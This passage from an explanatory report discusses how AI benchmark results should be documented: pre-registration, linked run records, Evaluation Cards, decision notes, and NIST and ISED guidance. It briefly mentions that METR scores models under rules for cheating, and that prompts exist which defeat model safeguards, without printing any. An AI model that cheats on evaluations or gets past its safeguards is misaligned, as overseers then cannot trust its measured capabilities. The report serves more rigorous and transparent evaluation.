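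The protocol allows changes because a trial run often reveals unexpected problems. A team can also name in advance which tests it will use during development and which it will save for the finished model. This makes it harder to try many versions on the final test and report only the one that scored best by chance.

Some teams can't publish a plan because it contains confidential prompts or describes an unreleased product. Carro and colleagues therefore let a team keep the registration private or share it only with a review board. A team could also publish a digest of the plan, like the one that identifies a container image, and release the plan later. The digest would prove that nobody had edited the plan since, but the team could still have registered five plans and released only the one that suited the results.

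A team could also run the evaluation first and register its plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers can prevent this by requiring changes to the plan, even minor ones, because the team can't apply them to an experiment it has already finished.

There is still little evidence that pre-registration improves AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six cases, but five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the form can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they don't show whether using it makes results more reliable. In response to the objection that planning adds paperwork, Carro and colleagues cite AISI, which said in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

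Evaluators almost never publish a pre-registration. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to one, and Reuel and colleagues found it filled in for 0.0% of their 635 benchmarks. Private plans would not appear there, so the true rate of pre-registration is probably higher, but readers can't check results against a private plan.

### Links and corrections

If a published score links to its run record, the page showing the score can stay simple without losing the test conditions. With Community Evals, the score on a model's Hugging Face page can link to the full Every Eval Ever record.

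The link is optional, however. Hugging Face requires only the benchmark, the task and the score, so a score can still appear without its test conditions. The EvalEval Coalition has written a converter that adds the link automatically, but so far only for MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K, none of which is an agent benchmark.

Before it posts a score, the converter looks for existing scores for the same model, benchmark and task, and flags a conflict if it finds a different number. Two correct scores from different set-ups would therefore cause the same warning as a typing error, and someone would have to open both records to find out which it is. Flagging the conflict is still better than silently replacing one score with the other.

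Links also stop working in a screenshot or a printed slide, but a designer can print the record's identifier under the chart so that readers can still find the record.

A link is useful only while the record exists, so it helps that Every Eval Ever corrects records without deleting them. OpenAI, by contrast, changed figures in its launch table for Astra, so a buyer who had copied Fable 5's original score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would later have found a different score there.

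Hugging Face gives model authors more control than this, letting them reject scores that others submit to their model's page and hide results there. Any record in the Every Eval Ever database would remain, but a buyer who looked only at the model's page would miss it. This is a weakness because developers have the strongest reason to hide a low score.

### One record for two kinds of reader

Reuel and colleagues asked technical and policy specialists what they need before they rely on an evaluation result. Four needs came up repeatedly:

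- Nearly all the technical evaluators, and most of the policy participants, wanted to know whether someone else could repeat the run.
- Policy participants in particular asked whether the documentation was good enough to interpret the score for their decision.
- Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the result.
- Both groups asked whether they could compare scores from different set-ups or different organisations.

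Evaluation Cards addresses these needs with two views of the same record. The summary view opens by default, and readers can switch to the research view for more detail:

| | Research view | Summary view |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | A list of the missing fields | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Scores that disagree | The size of the gap and the settings that differ | A warning in words |
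| Scoring | The type of metric, its range and any model used as a judge | One sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher" |

The summary view also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A policy adviser may need only a warning that the scores disagree, so as not to quote any one of them as fact, but a researcher who wants to know why they disagree needs the test settings. In many cases the research view can only list which settings are missing, because 95% of GPT-5's 213 results in the database lack a temperature or a length limit.

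The summary view can still leave out the condition that matters. "Higher scores rank higher" is true of OSWorld 2.0 under both partial and all-or-nothing scoring, so it wouldn't alert a reader comparing Astra's 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% to a difference in scoring. The separate warning about different set-ups might alert them, if both records included the scoring rule. Whoever writes a general summary doesn't know what each reader has to decide, so they can't tailor it to that decision.

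The interviewees liked the tool, and one called the time it saves "huge". But Reuel and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts, and systematic usability tests are still to come. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with the cards.

### A short decision note

Whoever prepares a decision can write the missing summary. It should include every condition that could reverse the recommendation and link to the record for the rest. To find these conditions, the writer compares the gap between the options' scores with the largest effect each condition could plausibly have on that gap.

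In the 100-task example, Model A leads by three points. The note should include the treatment of crashes, which moves Model A's score by six points, and the scaffold, which has moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. A difference in memory limits worth one or two points could stay only in the record. If Model A led by 30 points, the note could leave out all of these. The note should list any unrecorded condition that could matter as "unknown", since readers will otherwise assume that someone checked it.

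The manager's memo said only "Model A is better at coding". A note of about the same usefulness to a busy reader, but with the conditions, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to move the coding assistant from Model B to Model A |
| Results | A: 54 solved, 36 failed, 10 not started. B: 57 solved, 43 failed |
| What could reverse the order | A leads 60% to 57% without the unstarted tasks, and trails 54% to 57% if they count as failures |
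| Unknown | Whether both developers used the same scaffold |
| Chance | The standard error of the difference is about 7 points |
| Recommendation | Stay with B for now. The published scores don't favour either model |
| Next step | Run both on 200 of our own tasks, in our own scaffold. Switch if A leads by 10 points or more |
| Records | Links to both runs, with model versions and dates |

The ten-point threshold is roughly the smallest lead that would be statistically significant on 200 tasks. If the company compared the models task by task, a lead of about 7 points might be enough. A company that can easily switch back might reasonably act on a smaller lead. In any case, the company should write down its threshold before the test, for the same reason that researchers pre-register studies.

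The same kind of note works for a risk assessment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would list all three of METR's time horizons, each with its rule for scoring cheating, and the other evidence METR based its conclusion on.

### What official guidance asks for

The strongest official requirements are in Europe. Batzner and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as legally requiring reproducible risk assessments, and point out that current evaluation tools are not standardised enough for this. According to Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question, and draw on independent sources when they design them. These requirements alone would not make a company publish the settings behind a score.

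In the United States, NIST released *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. It took comments until March 31, and there seems to be no final version yet. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. Since following the guidance is voluntary, these organisations decide how much of the record outsiders see.

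The NIST centre behind the draft has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, under the new name, it requested comments on a further draft, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a separate NIST draft from July by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), offers templates for documents that the public will read.

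Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, names the conditions more directly. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is advice, in a series of posts by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It asks evaluators to report at least the following:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it applies to
- the metrics, the test data and how the evaluator scored the answers
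- the model version and settings, including the temperature and prompts
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

ISED also wants almost every score to have a confidence interval.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also covers how the results inform decisions. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. AI developers seldom publish how test results inform their decisions, which is why so few of the safety cases above count as documented.

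### Secret tests

Evaluators can't always publish everything. A test of whether a model can help build weapons may contain instructions for building them, and a description of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows other attackers how to repeat it. Even harmless questions lose their value if developers train on them.

ISED suggests disclosing different amounts of detail to three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and the model's developer may need the full details to fix a weakness. If the questions must stay secret, the evaluator can still explain how it created and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples.

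An evaluator can usually publish the temperature, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes even when the questions are secret, because these details contain no information about how to make a weapon. The exception is a set-up that is itself dangerous, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The evaluator could still say that it used such a prompt without printing it.

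Companies also want to protect their data and prompts during outside tests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NIST centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. By early May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Government readers may see conditions for such tests that the public never does.

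### Will people use these records, and can a bad test hide behind one?

Reuel and colleagues note that earlier forms and checklists, which evaluators had to fill in by hand, have not been widely adopted and repeat work already done for system cards. Their solution is to collect the information from existing files and accept partial records.

Every Eval Ever grew from just over 200,000 results in May 2026 to about 229,000. Its size is only weak evidence that developers have changed their habits, because many of the results came from public leaderboards. Only 27 of GPT-5's 213 results came from the model's developer. Community Evals may do more to change those habits, because a developer who submits a score gets a place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

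A complete record can still describe a bad test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, so their tool gives no grades or pass marks. Carro and colleagues similarly complain that forms evaluators fill in after the run can make questionable practices look respectable. Pre-registration does not solve this either, because a team can carefully plan to measure the wrong thing. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* accepts that registering a plan does not guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

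Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct repairs, so even a perfect record of a run would show some of those repairs as failures. If the record includes the individual answers, other people can find such faults. Hugging Face could trace the low DROP scores to line breaks and full stops because it had kept the models' answers.
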